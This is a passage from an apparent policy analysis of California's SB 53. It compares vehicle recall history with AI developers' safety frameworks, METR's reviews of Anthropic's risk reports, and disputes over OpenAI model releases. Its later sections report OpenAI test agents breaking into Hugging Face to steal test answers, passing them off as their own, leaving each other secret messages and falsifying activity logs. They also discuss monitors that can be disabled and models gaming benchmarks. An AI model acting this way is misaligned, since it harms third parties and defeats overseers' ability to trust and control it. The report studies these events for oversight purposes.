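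Takata made airbag inflators whose propellant broke down after years of heat and humidity, and some exploded and sprayed metal fragments at drivers. Starting in about 2000, it gave carmakers falsified test results, so they had reason to believe the inflators were sound when they certified their vehicles. NHTSA opened an inquiry in 2009 and closed it the next year, and Takata later admitted giving the agency incomplete and inaccurate information. European authorities had approved cars with the same inflators. Tests on new cars could hardly have revealed a fault that took years to develop, whether the carmaker certified the car or a government approved it.

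Toyota's case is closest to the kind of lie that SB 53 forbids. After a Lexus accelerated out of control near San Diego in August 2009 and killed four people, Toyota recalled cars whose pedals could catch on floor mats and assured the public that it had dealt with the "root cause". But it knew that some models outside the recall had similar floor mat problems, and that another pedal design could stick without a mat catching it. Prosecutors charged Toyota with fraud for misleading consumers.

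Toyota and GM each paid about 25 times as much to settle criminal charges as they did in NHTSA's main fines for these defects. Those fines were at or near the legal maximum, which was $16.4 million per case when Toyota first paid. Congress raised the maximum to $105 million in 2015. Prosecutors obtained the larger payments under general fraud law, in cases that took several years to build.

### What NHTSA could see

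Congress had already tried to shorten such delays. In 2000, after faulty Firestone tyres contributed to many fatal crashes, it passed the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act. Large carmakers must now send NHTSA quarterly figures on deaths, injuries, warranty claims and complaints, so that the agency can spot patterns early. They must also report recalls they make abroad. An executive who deliberately misleads NHTSA about a defect that has killed or seriously injured someone can go to prison for up to 15 years.

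The Act did not prevent the concealment at GM or Takata, and some of the new reports were badly incomplete. Honda admitted in 2014 that over eleven years it had reported 1,144 claims of death or injury and left out 1,729. Some of the omitted claims involved Takata airbags. Honda blamed data-entry and coding errors, among other causes, and paid $70 million.

Even accurate reports are useful only if somebody examines them. After the GM recall, the Department of Transportation's inspector general audited NHTSA and published the findings in June 2015. Carmakers had to sort reports into 24 broad categories, although an average vehicle may have more than 15,000 parts. They had wide discretion over which category to choose, so reports of a single fault could end up in several categories. NHTSA did not check whether the data were complete. One employee did the initial review of consumer complaints,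 which numbered nearly 78,000 in 2014, and set most aside. In 2023, the inspector general found that NHTSA still often missed its own deadlines for finishing investigations.

In 2015, Congress also authorised rewards for car industry employees who expose serious safety violations, on terms like those of the SEC's whistleblower programme. NHTSA made its first award in 2021, paying more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer who had reported that the company was slow to recall faulty engines.

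### Driverless cars and Cruise

NHTSA had no performance standard for automated driving when companies began testing driverless cars on public roads. In 2017, it asked them to publish voluntary safety self-assessments on twelve topics, such as how a car detects obstacles and what it does when a system fails. The assessments are the closest equivalent in vehicle regulation to an AI safety framework, because companies wrote them and did not need anyone's approval.

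In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot regulate, found that only 16 companies had published a voluntary safety self-assessment, though dozens were testing self-driving cars. It recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration make the assessments mandatory and evaluate them.

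In June 2021, NHTSA instead ordered 108 companies to report crashes, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. The order covers both driverless systems and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. NHTSA has since amended it several times. The current version took effect on June 16, 2025, and in 2026 the agency asked for approval to continue collecting the reports.

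Companies must report a crash if the automated driving or driver-assistance system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash had a serious result. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* lists deaths, trips to hospital and airbag deployments among the triggers. The 2025 version of the rule no longer requires companies to report a crash involving a driver-assistance system merely because the car needed towing. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, objected that NHTSA should have strengthened the programme.

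Crash counts can also make a careful company look worse. A maker whose cars transmit crash data automatically learns of more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain, so it has more to report. The order does not require companies to report how many miles their systems drive, so readers cannot tell from the counts alone whose cars crash more often.

The order's best-known test involved Cruise, a robotaxi company that GM controlled. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging.

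Cruise also met California officials the day after the crash. According to a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, Cruise staff planned to rely on a video to show what had happened, but a poor internet connection interrupted the playback, and nobody mentioned the dragging. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about it. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency.

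Cruise later paid three penalties over its accounts of the crash: $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report. The total, about $2.1 million, was trivial compared with the more than $10 billion GM spent on the project.

Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than the penalties did. California, unlike the federal government, required companies to get approval before running driverless cars. Its Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits on October 24. Cruise soon halted its driverless cars nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The suspension came 22 days after the crash, while the last of the three penalties came more than a year after it.

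## Studies of what AI developers' safety frameworks and system cards disclose

AI developers share no standard safety test, so researchers have had to devise scoring systems to compare the developers' safety frameworks and system cards. The scores are mostly low, and they reflect how much companies publish more than how safely they behave.

### Four sets of scores

Four scorings from 2025 cover most of the ground. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) graded companies' openness about their main models in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published the winter edition of its *AI Safety Index* that December. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks themselves. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined older promises in *Do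 AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

| Scoring | Sample | Criteria | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 13 companies | 100 indicators of transparency | Average of about 40 out of 100, from 14 (xAI and Midjourney) to 95 (IBM) |
| Future of Life Institute, winter 2025 | 8 companies | 35 indicators, graded by eight experts | C+ for Anthropic and OpenAI, C for Google DeepMind, about D for the rest |
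| Stelling and colleagues | 12 safety frameworks | 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries | 8% to 35% |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies | Eight commitments made in 2023 and 2024 | Average just over 50%, with OpenAI highest at 83% |

The average score on the transparency index had been 58 the year before. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35. But Wan and colleagues also replaced many of the indicators with harder ones and added companies such as Alibaba and xAI, which accounts for some of the fall. The index also covers much that has little to do with catastrophes. A developer can gain points by explaining where it got its training data, and the top scorer, IBM, does not make the most capable models.

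The Future of Life Institute's grades bear more directly on safety, because its experts considered companies' practices as well as their documents. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of systems more capable than people. The institute is an advocacy group and chose the panel itself. Another panel might have graded more generously, but it would have had to be much more generous to give any company a good grade.

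Stelling and colleagues' scores are more useful to a developer deciding what to fix. They found that a framework combining the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 52%. Hardly any company had stated in numbers how much risk it would accept, said which capabilities would make it pause development, or described a systematic search for dangers nobody had thought of. SB 53 does little to supply the missing figures for acceptable risk.

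Wang and colleagues tested whether companies had kept their White House commitments. Companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights from theft, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. However, the study could count only what companies had made public, so a company that protected its weights well but disclosed nothing about it would score zero, the same as a company that didn't protect them at all.

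Late publication is one of the easier broken promises to establish. Google promised in 2023 to publish a report with each significant new model, but it published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model to the public in March 2025. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in August. SB 53 now requires the report no later than deployment. Any effect of the law would probably be easiest to detect by comparing how many cards appeared on time before and after January 2026.

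All four scorings predate the law. The Future of Life Institute has since published a newer edition covering nine companies. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the new edition found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. This happened around the time the law took effect, but the timing doesn't show that the law caused it.

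No study isolates the effect of SB 53 on these documents. The law covered all the leading American developers on the same day, so there is no similar group outside it. Smaller developers fall below California's revenue threshold, but they make different products and face less scrutiny. The mining and drinking-water studies had thousands of mines and suppliers for comparison that the rules under study did not cover, whereas here there are perhaps a dozen companies in all. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models had also begun only five months earlier, and many of the same companies had to comply with both sets of rules.

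### What a system card leaves out

A system card contains the test results that a developer chose to publish. A reader who finds no result for a particular danger usually cannot tell whether the developer never tested for it or left out the result.

Published results also depend on how hard testers try to bring out a model's abilities, a process researchers call elicitation. Suppose a model succeeds at a difficult hacking task in 5% of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will almost always record a failure, but one who allows 50 has a 92% chance of seeing at least one success, and a criminal can easily make 50 attempts. Testers can also get higher scores by giving the model better tools or more time, or by removing the training that makes it refuse. Two developers could therefore honestly report opposite results for equally capable models.

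In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman reviewed evaluation reports from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Models often did well on biology and hacking tests, and the companies usually didn't explain why these results were consistent with safety. They also gave outsiders too little information to judge how well they had elicited the models' capabilities. A developer can write the summary that SB 53 requires without saying how many attempts the model had.

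Scores for good behaviour are even harder to interpret. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model acts as its developer intends, but that outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the model to game them. She adds that companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. This problem is more basic than secrecy, because a developer could publish everything it has and still leave experts unsure how dangerous the model is.

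Safeguards can also fail without readers of the system card finding out. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models protected by classifiers, programs that monitor conversations and block help with biological weapons. From then until April 2026, the classifiers did not cover the company's contractors' 133 million conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The public learned of the gap in August 2026.

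Anthropic disclosed this itself, in a long risk report that it publishes separately from its system cards. The report also described a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources, and a production training run that had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* noted that Anthropic did not have to disclose such alarming facts. Even with disclosures this frank, readers cannot check whether Anthropic has left out something worse. A competitor that published nothing similar might have had fewer failures, or might not have looked for them.

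### Models used only inside the company

The August risk report disclosed that Anthropic had an internal model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release. SB 53 would therefore never require a public report on it.

An internal model may be more dangerous than a public one because of the work it does. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (April 2026), Charnock, Moreno and colleagues focus on models that do "privileged tasks", such as writing the code that trains the next model, generating its training data or carrying out safety research. A misaligned model in that position could put hidden flaws into its successor. Their definition includes models also sold to the public, because the same model may have far more access inside the company than a customer would give it.

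The paper is a proposal and does not score companies. It sorts the information that developers should disclose into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance, and picks out four questions as the most useful for the least trouble:

1. Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
2. How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models in the areas that matter?
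3. What safeguards apply to the internal models?
4. What share of the changes to the system that trains frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

Answers to the last question would give outsiders a number to track over time. If a company's human experts reviewed 90% of the changes one year and 40% the next, readers would know that the company was relying more on its models to supervise each other, however it described its oversight. SB 53 does not require this figure. Charnock and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the European code of practice specifies what a developer must disclose about its internal models. California's quarterly summaries of internal risk are also confidential, so a developer would not face public criticism for submitting a vague one.

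Charnock and colleagues suggest a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of internal models changes significantly. The public would get a general account, and only regulators and trusted outside evaluators would get sensitive details. Publishing a description of a monitoring system could help an attacker, or the model itself, evade it, and news that a company had shifted computing power to internal research might lead rivals to do the same.

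They concede that outsiders could hardly verify any of this, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written record could be used against them later. That seems optimistic, because a false statement in a confidential summary is less likely to be discovered than one in a public system card, and the maximum penalty is the same for both. Their other worry, that a company required to disclose its internal failings may avoid looking for them, is more persuasive. Matthews and Postlewaite predicted similar behavior from sellers who must publish every test.

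The record of accidents during testing has the same gap. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test in July 2026. That month, KQED reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed failures to contain a model. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have had no such failures or may not have disclosed them.

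Outsiders have examined several companies at once only with the companies' agreement. In early 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced models, assessed the risk from AI agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot, and the companies had no right to approve the industry-wide publication. Such access can also directly change how a company handles safety. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses that no one could have found by reading a published framework. Anthropic then fixed some of them.

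### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 report, which covers its models as of July 15, is the best-documented case in which an outsider could compare what a developer published with what it withheld. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as low, up from very low in February.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this rating on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they could not do much harm without being noticed. The next three concern the models' inclinations: the misalignment Anthropic knows about should cause little harm, severe misalignment that affects everything a model does is very unlikely to have gone undetected, and misalignment that appears only in certain situations should do little damage. Two more claims concern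 safeguards, and the last two concern the completeness of the analysis and deliberate tampering by people. Anthropic called it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned in everything it did.

METR published its assessment of this argument in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight. For this review, they worked only from the internal version of the report and did not test the models or inspect Anthropic's systems. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it made no cuts, and the reviewers did not change any conclusion at its request.

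Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to its safeguards and its attempts to train good behaviour. Reassurance based on limited capability gets weaker with every new model, and new models were arriving every few months.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. If the developer's methods would rate 95% of safe models and 70% of dangerous ones "low risk", that verdict should lower the reader's estimate only to about 8%. If the methods would give the same verdict to just 10% of dangerous models, the estimate should fall to about 1%.

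The reviewers could also read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had admitted publicly that its monitoring missed some of its agents' work and that there were simple ways to disable it. It gave the details only in the private version, to keep them out of search engines and the data that future models learn from. That is a sensible reason, and SB 53 permits redactions on similar grounds, but people who read only the public version still came away with too favourable a view of the monitoring.

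METR found something similar when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the company's public and private statements. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but would have been equally consistent with 1.2.

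METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold in July. In its May review of the February report, METR (2026) had also agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of any report of the model automating a whole field of research. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought too small and too crudely worded to show much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

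In all three reviews, METR accepted the conclusion but criticized the case for it. A regulator with only the published documents could have noticed some of the weak arguments, but could not have seen the private figures or the withheld examples.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those companies' staff. It has still published harsh criticism, but when a company holds a veto, the public sees only the reviews the company allows. Anthropic has since changed the terms. In October it gave six METR employees access close to that of its own risk team and kept no veto over their risk analysis, as Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese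 outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun. Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information from METR's November review, though METR could say where it had done so and whether the missing material mattered.

### Whether binding promises became weaker ones

Anthropic's first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its models became dangerous faster than it could build the safeguards the policy required. The third version, published in February 2026, dropped this unilateral commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. It mentions delaying development only in narrower circumstances, such as when Anthropic believes that it is leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

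Anthropic gave three reasons. Tests had proved too ambiguous to show when a model had crossed a threshold. The political climate had turned against regulation, so the rules that Anthropic had hoped would bind its competitors had not been adopted. And a single company could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone, particularly security against foreign governments. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself unilaterally while competitors advanced rapidly.

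Other companies had loosened their promises earlier. In February 2025, Google DeepMind described the safeguards in its framework as recommendations for the industry and said they would protect society only if all the relevant developers adopted them. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protection. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, and would announce the decision publicly. In May 2025, Anthropic itself narrowed a security standard to exclude some threats from insiders, days before the standard was due to apply to a new model.

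These changes came before Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, so fear of its penalties cannot explain them. Competition could be a reason, and so could the fact that companies were getting closer to the thresholds. Suppose a three-month pause would cost a company $3 billion. If its promise has a 1% chance of forcing a pause in a given year, the promise costs an average of $30 million a year. If the chance rises to 50%, the average cost rises to $1.5 billion. A company may therefore make the promise sincerely and abandon it a few years later, even if the law hasn't changed.

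The law may still have affected how Anthropic divided its commitments between documents. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate "frontier compliance framework" to satisfy the statute and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute over this between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode. Calvin called the compliance framework a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on the company's internal use of models. Amodei defended both the framework and the new scaling policy as necessary for flexibility.

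The theory of binding promises predicts this separation. When a broken promise can lead to a lawsuit, a company has reason to put its ambitions in one document and its obligations in another. Developers' lawyers got a further reason in February 2026, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. But the separation also makes it less likely that SB 53 caused Anthropic to drop the pause commitment. Anthropic had already moved its legal obligations into the compliance framework, so the pause commitment was in a document it presented as voluntary. Competition is the better explanation and the closest to Anthropic's own account.

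Anthropic also promised more disclosure when it weakened its commitments to restraint. The third version of its policy introduced the risk reports, which it is to publish every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. The August report that METR criticised was one of these. In 2026, a reviewer could reasonably have raised the policy's score for transparency but would have lowered its score for commitments.

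A company that drops a promise to pause may still slow down. Amodei points to costly steps that Anthropic took over the past year, including strict filters on biological questions and a delay to its Mythos model. Cotra notes that in late summer 2026, after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that they had slowed some of their training to improve safety. Outsiders cannot tell whether a firmer promise would have made them slow down sooner.

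## The first enforcement disputes over AI safety claims

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and within six weeks a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it. As of early December, California appears to have imposed no penalty under the act. The disputes so far consist mostly of allegations and replies, with few official findings.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the wording of a promise

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards OpenAI will apply as its models become more dangerous. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level but could not rule it out.

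*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the accusation five days later. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety promises, argued that the framework required safeguards against misalignment for any model at this level, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. Such safeguards protect against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages its work. OpenAI had added safeguards against a different danger, people misusing the model.

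OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In its view, the misalignment safeguards applied only to a model that also had long-range autonomy, meaning it could carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

The dispute turns on a few passages in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and a note in the system card.

| Passage | What OpenAI wrote | Whose reading it supports |
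|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, list of safeguards | Require High-standard safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no mention of autonomy | Midas Project |
| Cybersecurity, description of the risk | Models that can bypass OpenAI's controls are a threat "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI |
| Long-range autonomy, planned response | Require a misalignment safeguards report if a model has High capability in any tracked category | Either, depending on whether the passage covers only autonomous models |
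| Appendix on misalignment | OpenAI can meet the standard by showing, through evaluations, that a model lacks autonomy | Midas Project |
| System card, February 2026 | The wording is "ambiguous", and OpenAI meant that both conditions must hold | OpenAI |

OpenAI's reading makes practical sense. Under the framework, staff should choose safeguards by first working out how a deployment could cause severe harm. If a misaligned model needs autonomy to cause that harm, a model without autonomy may not need the safeguard.

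The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. The list of safeguards, where a reader would look for OpenAI's promises, contains no condition about autonomy. OpenAI's reading also makes the requirement's entry in that list nearly redundant, because the passage on long-range autonomy already requires a report on any autonomous model with High capability. The appendix treats a lack of autonomy as one of five ways to satisfy the requirement, which would be odd if the requirement didn't apply to models that lack autonomy.

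*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary from 2025, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cybersecurity capability before the dispute began, but added "probably". Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, saw no ambiguity. The "probably" suggests that OpenAI did not invent the ambiguity, though it noticed it late, when doing so was convenient.

In practice, the readings differ mainly over whether OpenAI had to prove that the model lacked long-range autonomy. Both allowed OpenAI to release the model without further safeguards if it lacked such autonomy. The Midas Project's reading required OpenAI to demonstrate this with evaluations, while under OpenAI's reading it was enough that the company had not found such autonomy.

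OpenAI would have struggled to meet the stricter test. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a test of how well models carry out command-line tasks. It also acknowledged that its monitoring reviewed the model's actions only afterwards, which would not have been adequate for a formal report on the safeguards.

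The evidence about the model's autonomy was mixed. In simulated attacks, OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy", and American government testers found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours. But it solved none of the challenges in an outside company's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. OpenAI's experts may well have been right that the model lacked the autonomy in question, but their judgement was not the evaluation that the framework described.

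SB 53's good-faith exception might not have helped OpenAI, because the exception covers false statements, and departing from a framework is a separate violation. A court would have to decide what the framework meant. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against whoever drafted it, but no court is known to have decided whether that principle applies to a safety framework. Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a company releases a model.

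The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation. A week later, Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was building his office's AI expertise, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). No public enforcement action aimed specifically at the GPT-5.3-Codex release appears to have followed.

OpenAI said future versions of the framework would state its narrower meaning explicitly. That would remove the ambiguity by reducing what the company had promised, which theory suggests developers will do once their promises are binding.

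### Promises that are easier to check

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its legal obligations. In it, the company said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It said it would assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk.

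The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking this promise at least three times, according to the September article *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. Their system cards instead used the older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project said does not assess loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices meet particular legal requirements.

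This accusation is easier to test than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can search a system card for a tier. OpenAI might argue that it promised to assign tiers but not to publish them. Even if that were right, SB 53 separately requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. A card with no loss-of-control assessment would be hard to reconcile with that duty, since the act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading control. If the Attorney General proved three violations, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

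The second document also makes it less clear which promises are legally binding. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company will keep using the Preparedness Framework, including for practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic had similarly separated its voluntary and legal commitments. If the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute arose today, OpenAI could argue that the disputed safeguard was voluntary. A prosecutor could reply that OpenAI uses both documents together to describe its practices.

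Gallagher describes similar disputes at other companies. Google promised in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026, it updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said its evaluations of the earlier model still applied, and later said it had run additional ones. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate report. The Midas Project took this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which is plausible but unproven.

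xAI had made an unusually precise promise in August 2025, before SB 53 became law. It would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A number makes a promise easier to check, but a developer can still dispute which models it covers.

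### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal test of their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that the agent was its own.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) asked whether state law had required OpenAI to report the intrusion. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event, but only California's law was in force.

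| Kind of incident | What must have happened | The Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights | Death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Nothing near this scale |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | No injury needed, but the deception must meet further conditions | Disputed |

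The intrusion could have been reportable only if it involved deception that occurred outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena thought the models might have met the condition about deception, since they tried to pass off stolen answers as their own. But the models might also have been using every available means to solve the problem, and little was known in July about whether they had tried to hide their actions. The condition about evaluations was arguably met too, because OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, not for an attack on a real company.

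The condition about catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena reasoned that almost any improvement in a model increases what it could do, and that an intrusion with limited financial damage and no injuries was far from a disaster. But the condition concerns what an incident shows about future risk rather than the damage it did. A model's attack on a company nobody told it to attack is arguably strong evidence about that risk.

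California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, took the narrower view. At a legislative hearing on August 10, its deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet. His statement is the clearest official finding in any of these disputes, although as an agency's interpretation it does not bind a court.

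Some of the best evidence of deception came out later, in late August, when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, reported that OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs. The falsified logs make it much easier to show that the condition about deception was met, but they leave open whether the condition about catastrophic risk was met.

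The office defended the threshold to Mission Local, arguing that legislators never meant the act to cover all security breaches at AI companies. That argument is reasonable for a stolen employee password, from which the state would learn little about AI, but less convincing for an attack carried out by a developer's own models. The legislature had largely caused the problem late in the bill's passage, when it narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

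Arnold and Llerena point out that the rule is circular, because a developer has to report only if a model deceived it or has become more dangerous, but may need a thorough investigation to find that out. Even a mandatory report needs to include little more than the date and a short summary. They would instead require developers to report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, or expose failures of safety and security.

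OpenAI was therefore probably not legally required to disclose, but it could not easily have stayed silent because Hugging Face had already detected the attack, announced it and reported it to the FBI. A victim with weaker security might never have noticed. In September, Reuters connected OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed, according to Mission Local.

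OpenAI also set the terms of the outside investigation. METR and Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had responded. The public therefore learned a good deal about the models' behavior but much less about the company's. An official deciding whether OpenAI had followed its own framework would need the information the agreement excluded.

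### The return of the autonomy argument

The intrusion also weakened OpenAI's defence in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, at least for newer models, because the models involved had reportedly operated on their own for days. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, asked where the misalignment safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy. The intrusion doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February, but it shows how quickly a defence based on a model's limits can stop applying as new models are developed.

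Several experts also thought that the models had reached "Critical", the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that level in either of two ways:

- by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended, critical systems without human help;
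- by devising and carrying out a new strategy for attacking a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

Johnston thought a plain reading covered the intrusion, but he conceded that the words "of all severity levels" could be disputed. OpenAI did not answer questions about the threshold but promised a technical report.

In August, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused some internal work on the model until it could strengthen security. This is one of the few cases in which a developer visibly changed its safety conduct as its framework prescribed. The framework may not have been the only cause, because OpenAI was also facing public alarm, demands from state officials and the risk of another intrusion.

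### Investigations and lawsuits under other laws

State officials relied mostly on laws that apply to any business. In an August 3 letter, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. None of their states has a law like SB 53. They told OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers and to preserve eleven categories of records, including records of any earlier break-ins by its models and any staff concerns about test safeguards.

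They also asked OpenAI to stop all internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them safely. SB 53 gives California no power to order such a halt. A long halt could also leave OpenAI knowing less about how dangerous its models were, a problem that a demand for safer testing would avoid.

California opened its own formal investigation in August and had served OpenAI with a subpoena by the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state already had some influence over the company. Attorney General Bonta had said that his office won concessions when OpenAI restructured, including a commitment to prioritise safety (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

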